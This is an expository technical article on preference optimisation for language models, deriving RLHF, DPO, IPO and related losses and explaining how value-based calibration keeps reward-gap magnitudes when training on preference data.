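# Value-based calibration in language-model alignment: keeping reward magnitudes in preference optimisation

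## How preference optimisation turns comparisons into training

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses only the judgement of which response is better. Value-based calibration belongs to a group of methods that also use the size of the difference, so that a response far better than the other gains more probability than one that is barely better. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed and named the method in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* because they thought DPO and related methods leave reward values unused.

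Both groups of methods take their statistics and their objective from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From imitation to comparison

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y|x) for a response y to a prompt x. Researchers call π the policy. Pretraining on large amounts of text makes a policy fluent, but a likely continuation of a question is not always a good answer to it. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the probability of those responses. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language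 models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that imitation does not distinguish between an invented fact and a slightly wrong synonym, since both depart from the human text. Imitation also teaches the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones.

Comparisons avoid some of this difficulty, because a rater who could not write the ideal answer can often still pick the better of two. Zhao (2026) adds, in the deep-learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and yet choose confidently between two responses. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Ouyang and colleagues collected such pairs in bulk by asking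 labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Such judgements are noisy; these labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single number for its quality, r(x, y). Developers usually build one from the fine-tuned language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a number instead of token probabilities. What links that number to human verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If two responses have rewards r1 and r2, the probability that a person prefers the first is

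p = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so people should choose the first response about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 raises that to about 95 times in 100, and a difference of zero makes the two choices equally likely.

To train the reward model, developers minimise the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

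averaged over all pairs. When the model already scores the preferred response one unit higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. When it has the two the wrong way round by one unit, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the right order. It may seem odd that yes-or-no verdicts can produce graded scores at all. The grading comes from disagreement. If raters choose one sort of response over another 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1, because a larger difference costs more on the 27% of contrary verdicts than it saves on the rest. Since few pairs get more than a handful of verdicts, the model has to estimate these differences by generalising across many similar pairs, and they are estimates in the full sense of the word.

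The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same predicted preference as 2 and 1, and adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change any prediction. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, as Zhao stresses. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, but that single shift for the whole model does not fix the zero point for any particular prompt.

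### The objective and its best policy

The next step is to change the policy so that its responses earn higher rewards. Left to itself, this would drive the policy towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the fine-tuned model from which preference optimisation starts:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

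The average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A larger β penalises divergence more heavily. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

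In classical RLHF an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pursues this objective by trial and error. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm nudges the policy's probabilities accordingly, over and over. But the objective also has an exact solution on paper. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average over π of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

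Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the expression becomes −β times the log of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That divisor is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective is now −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, the policy being trained. The first term is at most zero, and equals zero only when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

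Suppose, for example, that only three responses are possible, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 0, and that β is 1. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20. Dividing these by their sum, Z(x) = 3.78, gives optimal probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. B is now more likely than A, though A keeps a good share because it had the highest reference probability. With β at 0.5, the probability of B rises to 0.81. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy, and as β shrinks to zero, the probability of the highest-reward response approaches 1.

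The partition function Z(x) is quick to compute for three responses, but for a real model the sum runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score each one. Averaging exp(r/β) over a sample of responses takes less computation but can be inaccurate, because the exponential lets rare responses dominate. At β = 0.1, a common setting, a response one reward unit better than another counts about 22,000 times as much, so an estimate can be badly off if the sample misses a few excellent responses. Either calculation would also have to be repeated for every prompt.

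### How DPO removes the partition function

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train towards this optimum without computing Z(x), and without a separate reward model or any trial and error. Their derivation runs the formula for π_opt backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

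Every reward is thus a log-ratio between two policies plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now take two responses to the same prompt and subtract:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

The term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards, and here it cancels. The Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but this difference, so the right-hand side can go straight into σ to give the probability that a person prefers y_w. What remains is to put the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π_opt and to choose its parameters so that the recorded verdicts become as likely as possible. That is the DPO loss:

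L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

again averaged over all pairs. It has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) standing where the reward stood. This quantity is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference policy and negative when training has made it less likely.

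In the toy case, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are −0.33 for A, 0.67 for B and −1.33 for C. The original rewards were 1, 2 and 0, so each has dropped by 1.33, which is log Z(x), and the differences between them are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and exactly one reward in each such family is an implicit reward, the one whose partition function equals 1. A reward written as a log-ratio can therefore express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

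At the start of training, π_θ and π_ref are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to σ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. The weight starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 2 and rises to 0.88 when it is lower by 2, so pairs whose rewards are in the wrong order get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

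DPO owes much of its popularity to its simplicity, and it performed well in its first tests. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. However, PPO trains online, on responses sampled from the model during training, while standard DPO trains offline, on responses collected beforehand. An early RLHF experiment suggests that this difference could matter, although it concerned the data for the reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers preferred the summarisation policy with online data collection to the offline one 71% of the time, but the two did about equally well at continuing text in a given style.

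### Four kinds of information in a reward

Reward values contain several kinds of information, and training methods differ in which kinds they use. For example, a reward model might score three responses to one prompt at 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, where the reference policy's responses average 2.0. On a second prompt, nearly all responses might score between 1.0 and 1.4.

| Information | What it tells | In the example |
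|---|---|---|
| Reward order | Which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher reward | 3.0 beats 2.8, and 2.8 beats 0.5 |
| Reward gap | The difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt | 0.2 for the first pair, 2.3 for the second |
| Reward level | How good one response is relative to what the reference policy usually produces for that prompt | 3.0 is 1.0 above the usual, 0.5 is 1.5 below it |
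| Scale across prompts | Whether a gap of a given size means the same on one prompt as on another | 0.2 is a trifle on the first prompt and half the range on the second |

Order and gap are the easiest to tell apart. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, contrast "which response is better" with "how much better". Level is harder to distinguish from gap. Suppose the first prompt had two more responses, with rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. Their gap is 0.2, the same as that of the two best responses, but both are far worse than what the model would normally write. Someone who knew only the gap could not tell a choice between two good answers from a choice between two bad ones.

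Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 between two responses means that the higher-scoring one is preferred in about 73 of 100 comparisons. This holds for every prompt, so in theory reward gaps on different prompts are measured in the same unit. In a trained reward model, the unit may vary between prompts, and scores out of ten from a human or a language model have no such unit.

Papers in this area often refer to "absolute" rewards without specifying whether they mean the gaps between rewards or the levels of individual rewards. "Calibration" here means making implicit rewards match given reward values in size. Mao and colleagues match the gaps, while Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, match the reward for each response individually. Both uses are unrelated to the more familiar sense, in which a model is calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies.

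### The datasets and the judges

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from a few public datasets. One is Anthropic-HH, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It contains conversations with an AI assistant, each ending in two alternative responses and a label for the preferred one. The AI company Anthropic collected the two halves of the data separately. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless in the other, where they also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Mao and colleagues use 161,000 of the dialogues for training and 9,000 for testing. The dataset has no demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, so Mao and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred responses, as did Rafailov and colleagues.

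Reddit TL;DR is a summarisation task. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million forum posts down to 123,169, keeping only those whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would affect the human judgements less. They released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, though *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the number as 92,000 and Mao and colleagues give 93,000. Anthropic-HH and TL;DR both supply preference pairs, which show the order of rewards. Reward gaps and levels have to come from a reward model trained on those pairs. By contrast, UltraFeedback, on which Xiao and colleagues trained Cal-DPO, includes GPT-4's numerical ratings of the responses.

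Researchers mostly compare two trained models by having a third model judge their responses. The judge reads a prompt with one response from each model and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response is picked. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against people's. On summaries from DPO, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while the humans agreed with each other 65% of the time. This is reassuring about GPT-4's individual verdicts, but its overall win rates were less so. GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate against PPO of 47% with simple instructions and 54% with instructions that also asked for concision, while people gave 58%. GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Model judges can also favour whichever response comes first, so Mao and colleagues ran every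 comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

Bias toward longer responses is a serious problem on AlpacaEval 2, a standard benchmark in 2024 with 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that simply asking a model for more detail could inflate its score. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by construction, but it scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for length with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the opponent's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length difference to zero then estimates the win rate at equal length. Under this length-controlled win rate, the same model ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's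 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large public site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some sensitivity to length remains, and preference-trained models tend to write at length, so a raw AlpacaEval win rate deserves suspicion when it is reported without the length-controlled one.

A reward model can also serve as the judge. Sun and colleagues took this furthest by treating one large reward model as the ground truth, using it both to label the training pairs and to score the trained models. Such a test cleanly measures how well a method optimises the preferences it receives, but it doesn't show whether people would like the results.

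## How order-based losses drop the reward values

Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers use a reward model to produce more of them. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers rank the responses by score and train on the ranking. Mao and colleagues show how this discards information with an example of three responses, y1, y2 and y3, whose rewards are 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9. y2 and y3 are almost equally good, and y1 is far worse, but the ranking would be the same if y2 had scored 0.15. A model that learns only from the ranking may therefore give y2 a probability closer to that of y1 than to that of y3.

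The reward scores are mostly lost when developers convert them into winners and losers. This happens before the mathematical step to which Mao and colleagues attribute the loss, where the policy replaces the reward.

### One problem behind three losses

The argument covers DPO and two other methods from 2023, RRHF (short for ranking responses to align with human feedback) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). RRHF and SLiC both push the probability of the preferred response above that of the rejected one, and neither has a reference policy in its loss. They began as practical recipes. Mao and colleagues show that all three methods can come from a single problem:

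maximise the average of r(x, y) − α(x) · [log π(y|x) + b(x, y)].

As before, the average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The functions α and b can be anything that does not depend on the policy, as long as α is positive. If b is zero, the second term is a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. If b is −log π_ref(y|x) and α is β, the second term becomes the KL penalty of RLHF.

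Their Theorem 1 gives the best policy for any such choice:

π_opt(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α(x) − b(x, y)) / Z(x).

The proof follows the same route as the derivation for RLHF, with α(x) in place of β and exp(−b) in place of π_ref.

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α(x) · [log π_opt(y|x) + b(x, y) + log Z(x)].

The last ingredient is a loss for training a reward model on preference pairs, and each method corresponds to a different loss. In the table, r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and δ is a margin that the developer chooses.

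| | RRHF | SLiC | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | β | β |
| b | 0 | 0 | −log π_ref |
| Best policy, before dividing by Z | exp(r) | exp(r/β) | π_ref · exp(r/β) |
| Loss on the rewards | max(0, r_l − r_w) | max(0, δ + r_l − r_w) | −log σ(r_w − r_l) |

All these losses contain only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Substituting the formula for r therefore cancels the partition function Z(x) and leaves a loss on the policy's probabilities that no longer contains r. For SLiC, this loss is max(0, δ − β log π(y_w|x) + β log π(y_l|x)). Mao and colleagues conclude that this substitution is why the methods use only the order of the rewards. They instead subtract the equations for two responses, which cancels Z(x) but keeps the difference between the rewards in their loss.

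The algebra is right, but the argument uses r with two meanings. In the pipeline, r is a finished reward model with known scores, such as 0.85 and 0.9. In the losses in the table, r is an unknown function that training has to find, and the only data are labels marking which response is preferred. Those losses contain no reward values even before the substitution, so replacing r with a log-probability exchanges one unknown for another and discards no scores.

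*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) supports this reading. It proves that minimising the DPO loss gives the same optimal policy as fitting a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and then solving the RLHF problem exactly. This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided the reward-model loss has a minimum.

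### One verdict or many

What a loss can recover depends on its labels. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefer the first. Let d be the difference between the two implicit rewards. The average DPO loss for this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at σ(d) = p, or d = log(p / (1 − p)). Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state this standard result for DPO as their Lemma 1. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then p = σ(r1 − r2), so the best d is exactly the reward gap.

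DPO can preserve reward gaps even though its loss contains no reward values. In Mao and colleagues' example, y3's reward is 0.8 higher than y1's and 0.05 higher than y2's. If these rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, people would prefer y3 to y1 with probability 0.690 and to y2 with probability 0.512. Given enough of these preference judgements, DPO would learn implicit reward gaps of 0.8 and 0.05. With β at 0.1, it would multiply the reference policy's odds of y3 against y1 by about 3,000, and its odds of y3 against y2 by 1.65.

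A developer who has a reward model can supply p without a large panel by computing σ(r1 − r2) from the model's scores and using it as a soft label, meaning a probability instead of a single winner. A panel would need roughly 6,400 human verdicts on one pair to distinguish a preference of 0.512 from an even split.

Standard DPO uses a single hard label, which amounts to setting p to 1. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−d)). It is 0.69 at the start, 0.37 when d reaches 0.8, 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10. It keeps falling however large the gap becomes, and nothing marks 0.8 as the right place to stop. The two pairs now look the same:

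| | y3 against y1 | y3 against y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Preference probability | 0.690 | 0.512 |
| Slope of the loss at the start, hard label | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slope of the loss at the start, soft label | −0.190 | −0.012 |
| Gap at which the loss is lowest, hard label | no finite value | no finite value |
| Gap at which the loss is lowest, soft label | 0.8 | 0.05 |

With hard labels both pairs push equally hard on the implicit rewards in the first step. With soft labels the push for the larger gap is about 15 times as strong. (The change in the model's parameters also depends on the text of the responses, so actual updates would differ somewhat.)

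The same sums can be applied to all three responses together, if training could move each implicit reward separately. With hard labels, y3 wins twice and rises, while y1 loses twice and falls by the same amount. y2 wins once and loses once, so it does not move and stays exactly halfway between them throughout training. Rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9 thus become evenly spaced. The error is smaller than in Mao and colleagues' illustration, where y2 ends up nearer to y1, but it is still large. With soft labels, the first step raises y3 by 0.20 and y2 by 0.17, in units of the step size, and lowers y1 by 0.37.

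Most of the information loss therefore comes from converting scores into single winners. Mao and colleagues made this conversion in their own comparison when they ranked the sampled responses by reward to make the preference pairs for DPO, SLiC and RRHF. It is also common with human labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of alignment as a voting problem, reports that many prominent projects reduce several annotators' verdicts to a majority vote. The learned ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which orders candidates by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, the candidates win 2, 1 and 0 contests, so the counts are again evenly spaced.

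The SLiC and RRHF losses do drop the reward values. Suppose SLiC's margin is 1, as in Mao and colleagues' experiments, and 69% of verdicts favour y3 over y1. The average loss is lowest when the scaled log-probabilities of the two responses differ by exactly 1, and this is still true if only 51.2% of verdicts favour y3. RRHF has no margin, and with any disagreement among the verdicts, its ranking loss is lowest when the two responses are equally likely. With more of these mixed verdicts, SLiC could learn which response is better but not the reward gap, and RRHF could learn neither. Grouping DPO with these methods as order-based hides the fact that its logistic loss behaves differently.

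### What even perfect comparisons leave open

A soft label for one pair gives the gap between the two responses' rewards but not the level of either, because the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary for each prompt. To recover a response's reward level from comparisons, one would need to compare it with a representative sample of the reference policy's output.

The reward gaps must also add up. If y3's reward is 0.05 higher than y2's, and y2's is 0.75 higher than y1's, then y3's must be 0.8 higher than y1's. Real preferences need not add up this way, even when nobody's preferences are cyclic. Wills and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can match all the preference probabilities only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. They also prove that when the log-odds don't sum to zero, a larger model does not remove the error.

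Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. When some reward function fits the preferences exactly, minimising the loss recovers the true probability for essentially every pair that the data compare. Otherwise, training finds the fit with the smallest average divergence, which depends on which pairs someone chose to collect.

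### When preferences have no noise

Azar and colleagues had a different concern, that hard labels make the KL penalty ineffective. If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. The optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero, however high a developer sets β to keep the model close to the reference policy.

Small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and the observed preference will be 100%. With one annotator per pair, the observed preference is always 100%. When a reward model provides the labels, a response that scores 0.9 beats one that scores 0.85 every time, so the observed preference stays at 100% however often the comparison is repeated.

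In one test, Azar and colleagues trained a policy with three possible actions on three comparisons that ranked them in a strict order, the same pattern of labels as in the y1, y2 and y3 example. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved the policy towards always choosing the top action, at every KL penalty strength they tested. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it is little evidence of how far a language model would go in ordinary training. The probability of each action in the tiny policy could be adjusted freely, and training repeated the same three comparisons many times.

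Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. Azar and colleagues write the RLHF objective in terms of preference probabilities, and find that under the Bradley-Terry model it maximises the average log-odds of winning. Log-odds grow without limit as a probability nears 1. Going from 99% to about 99.5% counts for as much as going from 50% to 69%. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a preference pair, the resulting loss is proportional to

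(log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))².

Multiplying the quantity inside the brackets by β shows that the target for the difference between implicit rewards is always 0.5. Because this target is finite, β again controls how close the policy stays to the reference. With two actions, a certain preference and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives the preferred action a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and approaches one half as β grows.

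IPO fixes the unbounded gap, but with hard labels it keeps no more of the reward than DPO does. Pairs with reward gaps of 0.8 and 0.05 both get a target of 0.5, which for y3 and y2 is ten times the difference in their rewards. Many verdicts on an isolated pair would help, because the best difference then becomes p − 0.5, or 0.190 and 0.012 for these two pairs. These values reflect the size of the gap, but they measure how often a response wins rather than how much higher its reward is.

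### Shared parameters and early stopping

In actual training, the implicit rewards and the gap between them stay finite, because a language model uses the same parameters for every response and developers stop after a limited number of steps. These limits don't necessarily restore the right reward sizes.

Shared parameters can do so to some extent. Reward models also usually learn from one hard label per pair, but raters disagree, and a model that generalises across similar pairs learns moderate gaps. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to RLHF. The optimal rewards for hard labels would be infinite, but regularising the reward model keeps them finite, which keeps the final policy near the reference policy. They argue that DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a reward model.

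DPO's policy also shares its parameters across pairs, so it should get some of the same benefit from human labels, which sometimes disagree. It should benefit less when a reward model produces the labels, as in the setting that Mao and colleagues study. Those labels are consistent by construction, so they contain less of the noise that would keep the learned gaps moderate, and a policy with enough capacity can learn to predict the winner of even a close pair.

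Sharing parameters across pairs makes the reward gaps finite, but their sizes then reflect the make-up of the dataset as well as the quality of the responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that when one set of parameters determines every margin, training can put one pair in the wrong order to gain larger margins on others. They survey a theorem showing that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, the fitted reward can be higher for one response even though every annotator prefers the other. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports a similar result for DPO. If no policy the model can represent matches the true reward, the reward that DPO fits depends on how often each pair appears in the data. DPO can then reverse preferences, or even leave the average reward below that of the base policy.

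Early stopping is a limited remedy because it keeps implicit reward gaps from becoming infinite without making them match the true gaps. Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard way to curb overfitting but do not measure its effect. Mao and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so their models were far from the limit in which gaps become infinite. If two isolated pairs each have a hard label and start with an implicit reward gap of zero, their slopes are equal at the first step, and their gaps and slopes stay equal at every later step. Stopping early therefore leaves both with the same moderate gap, even if the true gaps were 0.8 and 0.05. The learned gaps can differ only because some preferences are easier to learn than others, and an easy preference, such as one against a missing full stop, need not be important.

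### The case for cardinal feedback

All of this assumes that comparisons could reveal the reward gap under good conditions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) dispute this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, arguing that ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better, is the wrong data to collect, whatever loss is used afterwards. Cardinal feedback also records how much better the response is.

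In Theorem 4.1, they prove that an algorithm given only ordinal comparisons cannot always choose the model a developer most prefers from a feasible set, however many comparisons it receives. The proof uses two models that differ on just two prompts. Model 1 is better on prompt 1, and model 2 on prompt 2. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical comparisons, so the algorithm would pick the same model for both, and one of them would get the model they consider worse.

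In Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. A second model makes a stylistic improvement worth 0.2 units on each of the other two. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one.

The theorem is sound but depends on two assumptions. First, the comparisons have no noise, so the data contain no choice frequencies from which to infer the size of a gap. Second, no feasible model gives the best available answer to every prompt. If one did, the order alone would identify it. Whitfill and Slocum justify the second assumption by pointing to the KL penalty and the limits of a network's weights, and they found signs of trade-offs in practice. In a DPO run where they tracked 100 validation examples, the loss ended higher than it began on 27% of them. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers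 every possible preference and every feasible set, so ordinal training may still do well most of the time.

They also prove that if a developer's preferences over models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, then a reward function represents those preferences. This function is unique except that one can multiply all rewards by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each prompt. The choice of model therefore depends on the reward gaps within each prompt and their relative scale across prompts, but not on each prompt's zero point. Mao and colleagues' three-response example leaves out the scale across prompts.

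Noise in real comparisons can carry information about the size of reward gaps, which is a reasonable defence of standard practice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test by which data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. Noiseless comparisons are insufficient for choosing between models, because stretching all the reward gaps on one prompt can change which model scores higher without changing any comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference probabilities are sufficient because they determine every gap in a common unit.

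Whitfill and Slocum give two good reasons not to infer how much people care about a difference from how reliably they choose. The practical reason is that most datasets contain a single verdict per pair, so nobody observes the choice probabilities. The second reason is more fundamental. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns similar reward gaps to improvements of very different importance.

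They add some evidence from a new dataset, for which annotators said how much of a fixed budget they would pay to have one response instead of the other. The amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than they would under a logistic curve. This is weaker evidence than the spelling example, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in judging a given pair and makes no assumption about how gaps vary from pair to pair.

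Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, quantify the possible harm. They treat a trained model as a fixed set of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each query. The model can't distinguish every query, so it must sometimes use one strategy for many. A strategy that is never the best on any single query may still have the highest total value across those queries, and rankings undervalue it. They prove that, for any starting model and any algorithm, there is some measure of value for which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor of order √m, where m is the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons collected online. They also report an impossibility result for one form of Bradley-Terry noise, which weakens the reply from noise. Like Theorem 4.1, these are worst-case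 results, and they depend on a simplified picture of training.

The closest thing to a counterargument comes from the voting theory that Halpern and colleagues survey. They agree that comparisons from a varied population cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average reward, but a method can still choose one whose average reward is within a known factor of the highest. This result assumes that every annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor depends on η, which measures how sharply choices follow those rewards, so a high η means little noise. When η is large, the best possible worst-case factor is about η/2, and a method that works directly on the pairwise preferences achieves it. The guarantee therefore improves as choices get noisier, which fits the analysis of hard and soft labels. However, Halpern and colleagues are concerned with disagreement between people,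 while Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies even to a single developer with consistent views.

Whitfill and Slocum's experiments suggest that cardinal labels help in practice, though not on every measure. They compared DPO with a version that fits the implicit reward gap to the stated payment by squared error. In the cleanest test, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, and each method had to favour one of the two. The cardinal version favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. When they trained a language model on the payment data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for the cardinal version and 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each example by its payment widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%, while DPO did better on style. One would expect this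 pattern if cardinal training moves effort from trivial cases to important ones.

Another of their experiments nearly isolates the effect of converting scores into winners. A reward model served as the ground truth. DPO received only the sign of each reward gap, while the cardinal version received the gap itself and achieved a 50% higher mean reward. But the cardinal version also used squared error instead of the logistic loss. A third run, with the logistic loss and soft labels computed from the same gaps, would have separated the effect of the extra information from that of the loss.

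Whitfill and Slocum apply their theorem even to methods that use reward gaps, if the reward model learned from ordinal comparisons. Value-based calibration is such a method, because its reward model learns from human preference pairs. The model's scores can therefore capture how reliably people choose one kind of response over another. If Whitfill and Slocum are right about the spelling mistake, a policy trained to keep those scores would still not learn that the medical error matters more.

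## The value-based calibration loss and its tests

Value-based calibration (VCB) trains a policy so that the gap between two responses' implicit rewards matches the gap between their scores from a reward model. Mao and colleagues derive it from the same general problem as DPO, SLiC and RRHF, but use a different penalty.

### From the penalty to the loss

VCB starts from the RLHF objective but lets the strength of the KL penalty vary between prompts:

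maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · s(x) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here s(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards of the reference policy's responses to prompt x. Departing from the reference policy therefore costs more on a prompt where rewards vary widely, and less on one where nearly every response scores the same. Since s(x) does not depend on the policy in training, Theorem 1 applies with α(x) = β · s(x), and the best policy is

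π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / (β · s(x))) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/s(x) − β log Z(x).

The left-hand side is the implicit reward. The term with Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears when one subtracts the equation for a response y2 from the equation for y1:

β log(π_opt(y1|x) / π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π_opt(y2|x) / π_ref(y2|x)) = (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) / s(x).

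DPO's derivation includes the same subtraction, but there r is unknown. Here r is a finished reward model, so a developer can calculate the right-hand side before training starts. Mao and colleagues put π_θ in place of π_opt and square the difference between the two sides:

L_VCB = ( β log(π_θ(y1|x) / π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π_θ(y2|x) / π_ref(y2|x)) − (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) / s(x) )².

The value-based calibration loss is ordinary regression, with the implicit reward gap as the prediction and the normalised reward gap as the target. The loss is zero when the two are equal and, unlike DPO's loss with hard labels, rises again if the implicit gap exceeds the target. IPO has the same squared form, but its target is 0.5 for every pair.

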